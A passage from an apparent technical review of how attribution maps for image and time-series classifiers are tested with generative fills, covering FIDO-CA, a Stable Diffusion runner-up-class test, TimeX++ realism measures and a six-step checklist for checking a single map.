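That shows that a map can do well without an exact match between the two fills. It doesn't show how much of FIDO-CA's lead over the other generative versions comes from the match. A more basic problem is that the local and VAE fills also depend on the visible surroundings, so tests that use them may miss some of the same features the GAN does. If a map gives a dog's eye a low score because the inpainter restores it, a test with a similar inpainter will restore the eye too. Leaving the eye out then won't hurt the map's test result, even if the classifier relies on it.

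Scoring every map with several fills, including ones that no method used in its search, would be more convincing. If FIDO-CA still scored best with blur or an unrelated inpainter, the match between its search fill and the scoring fill could not be the reason. Chang and colleagues did not report such a test. FIDO-CA did have the best score in their tests on the saliency metric, which uses no fill, but it later scored worse than Agarwal and Nguyen's simpler search with blur on the deletion metric. Generative fills therefore have a little support beyond the circular test, but the evidence that FIDO-CA is the best method is weak.

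### Painting in the runner-up class

Cohen and colleagues use a generative model in the test differently. They ask Stable Diffusion to turn the evidence for the predicted class into evidence for the class that the classifier ranked second:

1. Choose photographs whose second-ranked class is one that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably.
2. Compute an attribution map and reduce it to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
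3. Hide the top-ranked 10% of patches, and have Stable Diffusion fill them with the name of the second-ranked class as its prompt.
4. Run the classifier on the result. The score is zero unless the second-ranked class is now first.
5. If it is, compute a new map for that class. The score is the share of its top patches that lie in the painted area or already supported the class in the original photograph.
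6. Repeat with larger areas, up to 50% of the patches, and average over the photographs.

Requiring a particular new class excludes cases where the prediction jumps to "jigsaw puzzle" because the image looks odd. To compare this test with older ones, Cohen and colleagues measured how far apart each test placed real attribution maps and random ones, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1:

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) | Vision transformer |
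|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The new test separates them best on the three convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, though it does only slightly better than blurring on ResNet-50. It ranks Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, above SmoothGrad on these networks.

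Shape may again explain part of this. Stable Diffusion can paint a convincing cat in one large hole but not in scattered patches, which is what random maps give it. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and compact, which makes the painting easier whether or not they mark the right pixels. A comparison with randomly placed compact regions would have tested this. The last scoring step is also partly circular, because it uses the attribution method under test to judge whether the repainting worked.

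Cohen and colleagues ran a user study with photographs for which their test and an older one ranked different attribution methods higher. Twenty-two people gave 656 responses about which map fitted the image and the prediction better. They overwhelmingly chose the map from the method that the new test ranked higher, and they agreed closely with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the new test ranks maps higher when people find them plausible. We can't infer much about the maps' accuracy from it, because the participants couldn't see what the classifier used.

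### Measuring the distance from real data

One can also measure directly how unusual the altered inputs are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* does this for TimeX++, its method for explaining predictions about time series. TimeX++ keeps the important parts of a series and trains a network to generate a realistic series around them. The paper compares the results with three simpler fills on three measures:

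- The log-likelihood under a density estimated from the real series. Higher is better.
- The KL divergence between the altered and the real series. Lower is better.
- The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity between the two groups with the average similarity within each. Lower is better.

These are the results for two of the four artificial datasets, FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV:

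| Data | Fill | Log-likelihood | KL divergence | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | zeros | −36.7 | 0.144 | 0.077 |
| | mean | −36.5 | 0.147 | 0.078 |
| | random background | −53.9 | 0.289 | 0.024 |
| | TimeX++ | −28.8 | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| | mean | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| | random background | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| | TimeX++ | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

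TimeX++ does best in five of the six comparisons. But on SeqComb-UV, the random background, which takes its values from the dataset, has the worst log-likelihood and KL divergence and by far the best MMD, so a conclusion based on a single measure could depend heavily on which one is chosen. TimeX++ is also trained with a penalty on KL divergence, which makes its good result on that measure less surprising. And a fill that simply restored the original would score well on all three measures, as it would on the Fréchet inception distance for images.

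The paper's tests on real data still use crude fills. On recordings of brain activity, replacing the 10% of values that TimeX++ ranked highest with the mean left the classifier's performance at 0.845. Replacing them with zeros lowered it to 0.355. When the replaced values were chosen at random, performance stayed at 0.94 with both fills. TimeX++ therefore beats random choice with either fill, but the size of its advantage depends mostly on which fill is used.

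### Six checks for one map

Benchmarks compare methods over thousands of inputs, and a method with a good average can still fail on a particular image. Someone who has to rely on a single map can check it in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Look at a few dozen of the filled images, especially those that hide the regions with the highest and lowest scores. If the hidden object has come back, or the inpainter has painted a new one, the score for that region is unreliable. If this happens in many of the images, don't use the map.

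2. Compare the classifier's output on filled images with its output on real ones. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and found that the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the VAE and GAN fills than with the others. For a single photograph, adapt Major and colleagues' check by filling patches of plain background and then the whole object. Reject the map if filling the background changes the probability about as much as filling the marked region, or if filling the whole object barely changes it although the object is the only visible evidence.

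3. Make the map again with a different inpainter, preferably of another type, and keep all other settings the same. Small differences are normal, such as shifted edges or a lower score for a dog's eye. If the main region moves to another part of the picture, neither map is trustworthy until a direct test, such as covering only the disputed region with noise, shows which region the classifier uses.

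4. Vary the random seed and the size of the mask cells. If the main region appears in only some of the runs, a single map is not enough. Two regions that take turns may each be sufficient for the prediction, like the two dogs, and the explanation should then include both. Adding noise to the photograph itself is a less reliable way to test stability. In an example from Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, random changes of at most 0.05 per pixel altered the predicted class in about half of the copies, and changes of at most 0.06 did so in 85%. A map should change when the prediction does, so compare only copies on which the classifier's output is nearly the same.

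5. Explain a different class, choosing one with visible evidence in the picture, such as "tennis ball" for the pomeranian with a ball. If the map still marks the dog's face, it probably shows what stands out in the photograph and not what supports the class. Guided backpropagation fails this check, as Kavak and Wachinger found. Two similar breeds of dog would be a poor choice, because the same features may support both.

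6. Plant a cue and see whether the method finds it. Add a small stamp to the training images of one class, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on them, and confirm that removing the stamp changes the copy's prediction. Then explain stamped images with the same inpainter and settings as before. If the stamp isn't among the highest-scoring regions, the method can miss evidence that the classifier relies on, and a low score in the original map doesn't show that a region is unimportant. Finding the stamp is a fairly easy task, since an inpainter can't predict it from its surroundings as it can a dog's eye. A harder version puts the same stamp in two corners, so that the inpainter could learn to copy one from the other.
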